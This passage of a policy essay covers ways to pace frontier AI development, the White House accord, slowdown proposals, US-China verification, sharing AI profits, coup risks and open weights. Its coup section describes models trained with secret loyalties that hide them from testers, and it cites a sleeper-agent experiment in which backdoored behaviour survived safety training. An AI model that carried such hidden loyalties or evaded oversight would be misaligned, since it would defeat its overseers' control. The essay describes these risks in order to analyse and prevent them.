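Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. American antitrust law is the obvious difficulty. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back better products could easily look like one. Customers who thought they had overpaid for worse AI could sue for three times their losses.

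The companies would answer that they were preventing a disaster, but a similar defence has failed before. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering makes buildings unsafe. The court held that it is up to Congress to decide whether competition is too dangerous.

Each company can still slow down by itself, and they can lobby together for a law that slows them all. They can probably also agree on many safety standards, though Felstead, whose work on antitrust came up earlier, thinks fear of a lawsuit may deter them from doing even that. Agreeing on how fast to improve their models would be the riskiest option.

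### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists what each company promised:

- controls to monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor to assess them
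- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. It also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so a company could comply fully without slowing down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

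The signers agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The White House's approval might not protect them from antitrust prosecution if they also discussed the pace of development there. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, although the companies argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it.

### Two proposals on one day

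On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published a plan for going further. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or selling it. A government agency or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Giving evaluators employee-like access would become compulsory.

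The newest proposal for slowing down would require a company with a much more capable model to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research.

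A wait like this has little effect when progress is slow but a large effect during an intelligence explosion. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to build one generation of AI, three months to build the next, and half as long for each generation after that. Six generations would take about 12 months. Five waits of 75 days would extend that to about two years, while five waits of 14 days would add only a little over two months. These delays are upper limits, because the laboratory could keep doing research with its older models while it waited.

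The law would also have to define "much more capable". A company that improved its model a little every week might never trigger the wait, even if the model became much more capable over a year.

Altman and Brockman want a different limit, on how much smarter than people AI may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could slip out of human control if it became too much smarter, so society should set the limit. It would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. OpenAI proposes that laboratories show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

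To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* words of a passage the probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on up to *p_N*, its perplexity is

(1/*p₁* × 1/*p₂* × … × 1/*p_N*)^(1/*N*)

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, this is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 1 would score 1.

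Perplexity is harder to fake than an exam score, because a model must have learned a lot to predict unfamiliar text well. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI measures it on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check the figures. A legal limit on perplexity alone would push laboratories toward techniques whose gains it misses.

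| | White House accord | Amodei's plan | Altman and Brockman's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Nothing about pace | Use of a much better model to build the next one, and models whose safety lags behind their capability | How much smarter than people AI becomes |
| How to measure it | Audits of each company's controls | Days of waiting, capability thresholds and outside tests | Perplexity and other tests |
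| Who sets the terms | The companies | The law | Laboratories, by agreement |
| What happens to a violator | Nothing specified | Regulators can block training, internal use or release | Nothing specified |

The two November plans are less opposed than they look. Amodei's law needs a common measure of capability, and he welcomed OpenAI's as a step towards one. Somebody would have to enforce Altman and Brockman's limits. OpenAI complains that a laboratory that slows down cannot tell whether the others have too, and evaluators inside every company would largely solve that problem.

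### Objections from Sacks, Huang and Zvi

Sacks has long suspected that Anthropic wants rules that would keep its competitors small. In October 2025 he accused it of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated company. Auditors, evaluators and secure computing clusters would cost a much smaller company trying to reach the frontier about as much as they would cost Google, but Google would hardly notice the expense.

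Amodei's plan partly addresses this, because it exempts companies well behind the frontier. He would also let states pass stricter rules in most areas and keep companies liable for negligence even if they had obeyed the law, though an established company would normally want a federal law to prevent both. The cost to a company just reaching the frontier is still a fair worry. Public money for testing would reduce that cost, so I think Sacks's objection bears more on how to design the rules than on whether to have any.

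Huang, whose company sells the chips, dissented from the September call. He has argued for years that people like Amodei exaggerate the dangers, and in Paris in June 2025 he said that AI becomes safe through open development, not through a few companies working in secret. The Hugging Face break-in weakens the charge of exaggeration because it happened. But the botnet Amodei describes is a forecast, and Huang can reasonably ask for more evidence before anyone slows an industry because of it. Huang did sign the accord, which treats unauthorised hacking by AI as a problem that companies must prevent.

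In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports most of the plan but thinks it is too weak. He doubts that the audits would have much force and thinks a company could easily game a compulsory risk report. He adds that evaluators aren't getting the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets. The companies also kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown, according to a *Washington Post* report described in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

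### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments were drifting apart on AI before their leaders met. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) covers a six-week period in which the G7 invited AI executives to meet its leaders in France and the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva.

When Trump hosted Xi in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House included the channel in a fact sheet, which Amodei cites with approval. The fact sheet is one government's account of the meeting, so it is weaker than a text that both sides have signed.

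The talks in Shenzhen in November produced even less in writing. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay under human control. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In Lima in November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that in their published accounts.

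None of these commitments limits how capable AI may become or how fast it may advance. An incident channel could still be useful, because if an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident.

Beijing's public response to Amodei's call was hostile. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party tabloid, described it as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto. The charge had some basis, because Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to deny it chips. A Chinese official could read the essay as a plan for China to slow down much more than America.

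### What inspectors would have to check

Suppose the two countries agreed to ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models. Each would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, where the chips were and what they were being used for.

Chips are the easiest part of an agreement to verify because only a few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors could record them as they left the factory and later visit data centres to count them. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles is a precedent. Each country kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. But AI chips are smaller and much more numerous than missiles, and companies have already sold millions of them without any such record.

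Large data centres are also hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws around 140 megawatts and gives off nearly all of it as heat, which satellites can detect. Working at 40% of its maximum speed, it would reach the limit in about 29 days. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would draw only about as much power as 1,000 American homes, but would take eight years to reach the limit.

The danger lies between those sizes. If a register missed 1% of a million chips as good as the H100, a government could gather the 10,000 unregistered chips and reach the limit in under ten months.

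Better software would make small clusters more dangerous over time. If it has the same effect as doubling the number of chips every six months, then after two years a developer could build an equally capable model with a sixteenth of the computing power. The hidden 1,000 chips would then take about six months instead of eight years. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit, and at some point it would cover computers that universities and ordinary businesses use.

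Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The owner would declare how it had trained the model, and inspectors would repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the training and check whether the fingerprint matched. They could catch a false declaration without repeating the whole run. They would still need a secure place to run these checks, since neither country would let the other's inspectors take a copy of its best model.

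These checks would miss some progress. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which looks a lot like answering customers' requests. A researcher can find a better algorithm with a small experiment or none at all. A government could keep its own training runs within the limit while stealing a model from a country that had not signed. Amodei's waiting period would be especially hard to check from abroad, because a Chinese inspector would have to know which model was helping Anthropic's researchers on a given day.

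An agreement can leave out what the parties can't check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to tell underground tests from earthquakes, but the Soviets would accept no more than three. Both countries kept testing underground for decades. An AI agreement that covered only the largest training runs would have a similar gap, which would matter more if most progress came from algorithms and reinforcement learning.

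### Slowing down without China

Negotiating inspections might take years. The AI Futures Project, the group whose scenario Gan used, recently published *AI 2040: Plan A*, an ambitious plan in which countries coordinate before the United States seriously regulates its own companies. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* now suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. American rules would not need China's consent, and they would give inspectors and companies some practice.

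A slowdown by American companies alone would shrink their lead over Chinese ones. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Most public estimates are shorter. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese ones continued at the current American pace, a three-month lead would disappear in six months. With a nine-month lead, American companies would still be three months ahead after a year.

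That calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese laboratories rely heavily on distillation and on seeing what works in America, they would slow down when American laboratories did. If they could manage only 60% of the current American pace without new American models to learn from, a three-month lead would last two and a half years. Nobody knows the right percentage. The nearest thing to a test was the summer when American companies tightened their defences against distillation, and people still disagree about what it showed.

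Zvi thinks China is less able to push the frontier forward than its distance behind the United States suggests, so he sees less danger in an American slowdown than Amodei does. Amodei accepts moderate delays but rejects a full pause. He wants Congress to protect the American lead by passing three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location.

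Stricter chip controls would make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they would give China a reason to reject a joint slowdown and build a chip industry that foreigners cannot inspect. Washington could instead offer to sell China more chips in return for location checks and inspections. China would gain computing power, and it would keep the chips if it later expelled the inspectors.

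## Who would gain, and who would rule, if one contender won

If the contenders don't slow down together, one of them might gain a lasting lead, but that is far from certain. The owners of the winning company, the people of its home country and everyone else would gain very different amounts, and some of them might end up worse off, though American politicians who want "us" to win usually mean the whole country.

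Suppose the winner is Alder, the fictional company that reached AGI in March. Suppose also that Alder is American and ends up with yearly profits equal to 2% of world output. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so Alder would make about $2.4 trillion a year, far more than any company ever has.

### Owners, citizens and foreigners

At the federal rate of 21%, Alder would pay about $500 billion in corporation tax, and the other $1.9 trillion would belong to its shareholders. A founder with a 2% stake would have a claim to $38 billion a year. Many Americans own a few shares through their pensions, but the richest tenth of households hold close to nine-tenths of the shares American households own. Some of Alder's owners might be foreign. MGX, an investment company backed by the United Arab Emirates, is one of the main funders of OpenAI's Stargate project, as Negele, Juijn and colleagues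 note in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025).

Most other Americans would gain through taxes and prices. If the government shared out the $500 billion equally, each person would get about $1,500 a year. They would also get cheaper services and perhaps better medicine, but some would lose their jobs or have to accept lower pay.

People in other countries would get cheaper services too, but they would have no claim on the American tax, and many could lose income. In the Philippines, about 1.8 million people work in call centres and other outsourced offices, mostly for foreign customers. If Alder's AI took over that work, money that now pays their wages would go to Alder, and the Philippine government would lose revenue while it had more unemployed people to support. Poor countries have often grown richer by offering cheap labour, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues,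 2020) warns that AI could close that route.

These countries might also become dependent on Alder. Negele and colleagues describe a possible world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the makers decide who gets their systems and on what terms. A country whose banks and hospitals ran on Alder's AI might be richer, but its government would hesitate to defy Washington.

### From wages to profits

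In most rich countries, workers get more than half of national income, and the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and patents, get the rest. Machines have replaced particular kinds of labour for two centuries, but people have moved to work that machines couldn't do. AGI might be different because it could do the new work too.

If an AI can do an accountant's job for $20,000 a year, no employer will pay a person much more than that for the same work. Cheaper chips lower this limit on pay further, and an accountant who retrains as a paralegal faces the same problem. The money employers used to spend on salaries then goes to the owners of the AI, chips and data centres.

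Whether this happens across the economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can replace human work with automated work. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that if it is below 1, firms need both kinds of work, and wages rise as automation spreads. A hospital with excellent AI diagnosis would still need nurses, for example, and might pay them more. If it is above 1, firms can switch to machines, and workers' share of income falls.

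Workers can be better off even with a smaller share of a country's income. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which workers get 60, and AGI triples its output to 300. If the workers' share falls by half, to 30%, they get 90. If it falls to 15%, they get 45 and the owners get 255. A tax of about 6% on the owners' income, paid to the workers, would bring them back to 60. A country this rich could easily afford to compensate workers, but they would have lost much of their power to insist on it, because strikes achieve little when employers don't need the workers.

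Amodei worries about an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". The usual reply is that people would still have comparative advantage. As long as computing power is scarce, companies will use it for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people, even if AI could do that better too. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one to save time for legal work. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect some jobs to survive, but it doesn't guarantee that they will pay enough to live on. Amodei also thinks AI may advance too fast for people to adjust.

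Economists disagree about whether there will be much to share. Some expect growth of more than 10% a year, but Negele and colleagues cite a prediction by Daron Acemoglu of MIT that AI will add only 1.1% to 1.6% to output over ten years in total, which would be too little for Alder ever to make its $2.4 trillion.

### When competition helps the customers

Suppose a piece of legal work costs $100 when a person does it and $5 when Alder's AI does it. If nobody else has such an AI, Alder can charge $90, keeping $85 and saving its customer $10. If its rival Birch has an equally good one, they will undercut each other until the price is close to $5, and the customer will save nearly $95. Even a slightly worse rival helps customers, because Alder can't charge $90 if Birch does nearly as good a job for $10.

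Customers everywhere gain most when the race is close, because the more completely one company wins, the less of the gain it has to pass on to them.

So far the race has been close, and prices have fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Better chips and software explain part of that, but a monopolist would have had little reason to pass the savings on. The estimate is for the price of matching older models, and customers who want the newest one still pay much more.

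Competition might not last, because a frontier model costs a great deal to develop and very little to serve to one more customer, which favours a few large companies. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a general system can use what it learns in one industry to do better in another, so the largest company may keep getting stronger. They also say that skills might transfer badly, leaving a different company dominant in each industry. If the model makers did compete away their profits, suppliers of something scarce, such as advanced chips, might collect the money instead.

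Low prices also don't replace a salary. A lawyer who loses her job to Alder can get free medical advice and very cheap software, but she still has to pay rent, and AI doesn't create more land in central London.

### The Windfall Clause

Under a Windfall Clause, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O'Keefe and his colleagues, who worked on the idea at the University of Oxford, offered illustrative brackets that work like those of an income tax. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

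Alder's profits are 2% of world output, so it would owe:

- nothing on the first 0.1% of world output ($120 billion)
- 1% of the next 0.9% ($1.08 trillion), which is 0.009% of world output, or $10.8 billion
- 20% of the remaining 1% ($1.2 trillion), which is 0.2% of world output, or $240 billion

The total is 0.209% of world output, or about $251 billion a year. That is 10.45% of Alder's profits. The same brackets give these results for other companies:

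| Profits as a share of world output | Amount owed as a share of world output | Amount owed as a share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 0.809% | 16.2% |
| 10% | 1.809% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 6.809% | 34.0% |

If Alder's $251 billion were split equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $30. If it went only to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get about $300 a year, which would change many of their lives. The effect therefore depends heavily on who distributes the money. O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributors to be effective, accountable and legitimate, and acceptable to the companies, but they leave most of the design for later.

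A company's directors have to act in its interest, so it isn't obvious that they may promise away so much. The answer O'Keefe and colleagues give is that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. An earlier and shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause* by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), works through an example. A company has a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060, when it would start to owe $488 billion a year. Allowing for the odds and the long wait, the promise costs $649 million today, about 60% more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in 2015. (They take 10% off for each year of waiting. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion.)

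That argument weakens as AI improves. If a company now saw a 10% chance of owing the same amount starting in ten years, the promise would cost it about $207 billion today, which no court would treat as ordinary charity. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that time was short for this reason. No leading AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause since then.

A signed clause would be a contract, so whoever was due to receive the money could sue for it. O'Keefe and colleagues have good answers to the simplest ways a company might avoid paying. The clause can cover subsidiaries, so moving profits between them wouldn't help. Selling the AI to a company that hasn't signed wouldn't help much either, since the sale price counts as profit. It would be harder to stop Alder from spending its income on research and rented computers so that it never reported much profit. AI companies already spend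 on that scale, so one of them could become the most powerful company in the world and owe nothing under the clause.

Governments could also tax the money before it was donated. The clause might excuse a company from paying if its taxes and donations together became too high. If it did, Washington could raise Alder's taxes until nothing was left for foreigners.

The clause would also do little to calm a race between countries. In Tan's model, neither country would rush to deploy AGI only if the loser were guaranteed about 49% of the prize. Under the clause, Alder would give up about 10% of its profits, and China would get only part of that.

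OpenAI once made a related promise to cap its first investors' return at 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit took a stake of about 26% instead. That stake will be worth more to the non-profit than the cap would have been if AI profits are modest, but far less if they are enormous.

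### Public funds and taxes

A government can take the money without a company's consent. On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax on the largest American AI companies, equal to 50% of their stock. The shares would go into a public fund. His Senate office values the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and expects it to pay out 5% a year, or a little over $1,000 for every American.

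The fund couldn't pay 5% out of the companies' profits at first. If investors value a company at 30 times its yearly profit, paying out all of that profit would give shareholders only 3.3% a year. The fund would have to sell shares each year or depend on their price continuing to rise. But if Alder made $2.4 trillion, half of its after-tax profit would come to about $2,800 per American.

Bernie Sanders's proposal for public ownership of AI companies is modelled on funds built from oil money. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* describes Norway's fund, now worth $2.3 trillion, and Alaska's, which usually pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Norway and Alaska already owned their oil, but private investors own the AI companies. Sanders answers that AI comes from the public's books, songs, code and research. *Democratising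 AI* (2023) also lists paying for the human work behind AI as one reason to share its profits.

The bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026), so a company just below that line would have a strong reason not to grow. The Windfall Clause avoids this problem because what a company owes rises gradually. Under the bill, companies that run both AI and other businesses would also have to split them up, and Google's AI is hard to separate from its search engine.

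A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that this gives the government control of the companies and a motive never to let them fail. The plan would also give voters a reason to oppose a slowdown, since their yearly payment would depend on how well AI companies did. A president who packed the commission would have half the votes at every large AI company in the country.

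Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports that OpenAI has its own proposal, a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, but leaves open where the fund's first money would come from. Altman has separately suggested a levy on large companies, which he described in 2021 as 2.5% of their market value a year, payable in shares. If a fund took 2.5% of everyone else's shares each year and kept them, it would own 22% of each company after ten years and reach Sanders's 50% after about 27.

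OpenAI also suggests higher taxes on capital gains and on corporate income from AI, according to The Decoder. The company calls all these ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Its firm offer there is a programme of research grants of up to $100,000, plus credits for using its models.

If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Amodei would fund a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax. Before then, he would subsidise employers who keep their staff and top up the wages of people who have to take worse-paid jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that in January he told billionaires they would get "a bad version designed by a mob" if they didn't support a good version of such a tax. Anthropic has put an initial $200 million into research on how AI affects jobs and the economy (Fortune, 2026). Musk wants the federal government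 to send out cheques for a "universal high income".

A company gives up little by supporting a tax that Congress hasn't passed. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their trouble making a profit. A government that owned part of them would be more reluctant to let them go bankrupt.

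Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, Tom's Hardware reported, and the administration seems to prefer giving people assets to sending them cash. A 2025 law already does something similar on a tiny scale by putting $1,000 into an investment account for every American baby born from 2025 to 2028. If AI multiplied share prices by ten, each of those children would have $10,000, but everyone older would get nothing from the scheme.

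| Proposal or promise | Where it stands | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | No leading AI company has publicly signed one | Courts, if a company signed |
| Sanders's fund | A bill before the Senate | The federal government, if it became law |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | An idea for discussion | Nobody, until a government adopts it |
| Anthropic's research money | An initial $200 million announced | Mainly public pressure |
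| Anthropic's founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth | A personal pledge | Mainly public pressure |

### Sharing with poorer countries

None of the American funds would pay the call-centre worker in Manila. Under a Windfall Clause, a company could promise money to people in any country, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider the clause's main advantage over most taxes. They also hope that a promise to share would make countries less anxious about losing the race.

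Governments could share AI itself instead of the profits. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund, financed by voluntary contributions, to help developing countries build skills, data and affordable computing power. The fund would probably not pay for one of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building in 2024.

Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would spread AI's benefits to developing countries. If members agreed on common rules for approving medicines, for example, a drug that AI helped design could reach patients in all of them sooner. That would be worth a lot even to a country with no chips. But governments outside the coalition would get less, which Amodei intends as an incentive to join.

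A poor country that receives chips can keep them, but they need electricity and lose their value within a few years. A downloaded open-weight model is more dependable than access to a supplier's servers, but the country will get a better one only if somebody publishes it. For now, more of this sharing of models comes from Chinese companies than from any treaty, and those companies could stop publishing at any time.

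### Taking over a state without soldiers

Whoever controlled the winning AI could also gain power at home. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025.

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were visibly reluctant, members of parliament climbed over the fence to get in, and they voted the decree down within hours. A president with the obedient robot army that Aschenbrenner describes would not have had to rely on reluctant soldiers.

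Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways it could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that one person. Each step can look like modernisation until nobody is left who could refuse an order.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company trains its models to serve him and to hide it. They help to build the next models and pass the loyalty on. The army buys them, they pass its security tests, and one day they act on his instructions.
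- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or a government have an AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design. They use it to gain power step by step, until nobody can stop them.

Nobody has attempted any of this. Negele and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, say the case for worrying about it is still mostly theoretical. Open loyalty also requires robots and software that can run an army, which no country has. Secret loyalty is easier to imagine with today's technology. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Plotting a coup would take a far more capable model, but the experiment shows that a model's behaviour can stay hidden from the people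 who test it.

Forethought recommends that AI companies write rules against helping with a coup, enforce them on their own executives, check their models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments set limits on their own use of AI, supervise the companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

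Buying from several suppliers would protect a country against a disloyal company, because no single company's models would control the whole army. It would offer less protection against a president who wants obedient AI. If one company objects, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, the government can turn to the supplier that objects least.

This safeguard also conflicts with the goal of slowing the race. Several strong companies keep one another from becoming too powerful, but they also compete, and in Gan's model each additional competitor makes a catastrophe more likely. A single national project would end that domestic competition but put all the power in one place.

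### Whether a democratic winner would stay democratic

The argument for getting there first assumes that a democracy with overwhelming power would remain a democracy. Amodei doesn't take this for granted. He points out that companies can take on the qualities of a state too, as the East India Company did, and proposes several protections:

- Autonomous weapons must answer to courts and legislation as well as to commanders, for instance through a legal panel that can switch them off.
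- Nobody may use fully autonomous weapons inside the country.
- The government may no longer buy Americans' personal data in bulk and analyse it for surveillance.
- Anyone the government takes action against has a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own.
- AI companies must have stronger internal checks than ordinary companies do.

Such laws work only if the government obeys them, so it would help to build some of them into the AI systems themselves. An AI that refuses illegal orders could do what the reluctant soldiers did in Seoul. But somebody has to train it to tell legal orders from illegal ones, and in a real crisis both sides would claim to be acting legally. If Alder trained it, Alder would in effect be deciding when the army obeys the president.

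A democracy could also decay without a coup. Governments listen to ordinary people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Britain, for example, gave the vote to all adult men and many women in 1918, after they had made enormous sacrifices in the First World War. Negele and colleagues describe how lasting unemployment and the concentration of wealth could weaken the basis of political participation, so that elected institutions struggle to restrain whoever controls the AI.

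Oil states are the closest precedent. Many governments that live on oil money instead of taxes pay little attention to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and it still is, so a country can become very rich from one source and keep its strong institutions. That is encouraging if a democracy wins the race, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Norway still needed people to work as police officers, judges and soldiers, and AGI might do those jobs.

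The danger is probably greatest if the power comes quickly and in secret, before legislators and courts understand what has changed. A crash programme to beat China would probably be both fast and secret.

### Giving the models to everyone

One way to keep a few people from controlling the best AI would be to give it to everybody. Mark Zuckerberg has been the best-known advocate of this among company heads. In 2024 he argued that publishing model weights would stop power from concentrating in a few companies and spread the benefits around the world. In 2025 he contrasted his idea of "personal superintelligence" with a future in which a central AI does all the valuable work and people live on handouts.

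Zuckerberg's latest essay, *The Future Is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), favours the United States over its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the essay's support for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Publishing a model does not slow rivals, because they can download it too.

Meta would benefit from free models because it makes its money from advertising, so they hurt it less than they hurt competitors that sell access to AI. The argument for open weights still has merit. No company can charge monopoly prices for an open model, no government can cut off a foreign hospital's access to it, and a citizen can check an official's claims with a model that the official doesn't control.

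The objection to open release is that it spreads dangerous abilities too. Users can remove some of an open model's safeguards by training it a little more, as Negele and colleagues point out, and the developer can't recall it afterwards. If a billion people had a model and only one in ten million would use it to start an epidemic, that would be 100 people, and one success might be enough. For hacking, wide release also helps the defenders, who can find and fix the same flaws. Amodei thinks biology is different because attackers have a strong advantage. Making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than sending out a software update.

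Keeping models closed doesn't fully solve this, since spies and criminals may steal them. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

Releasing a model's weights also spreads power less evenly than access to the model, because the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, need so many chips that most people can only use them through a company. A government with a million chips could run thousands of copies at once to watch its citizens or design weapons, while a citizen pays for a few minutes of using the same model.

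As a compromise between publishing everything and keeping everything private, developers could give a new model first to the people who defend software and public health, then publish it a year later if outside testers found no serious danger. In the meantime, courts, legislators and opposition parties could have access to the same AI as the president. That would do more to prevent a coup than publishing the weights, which would also let any terrorist use the model.
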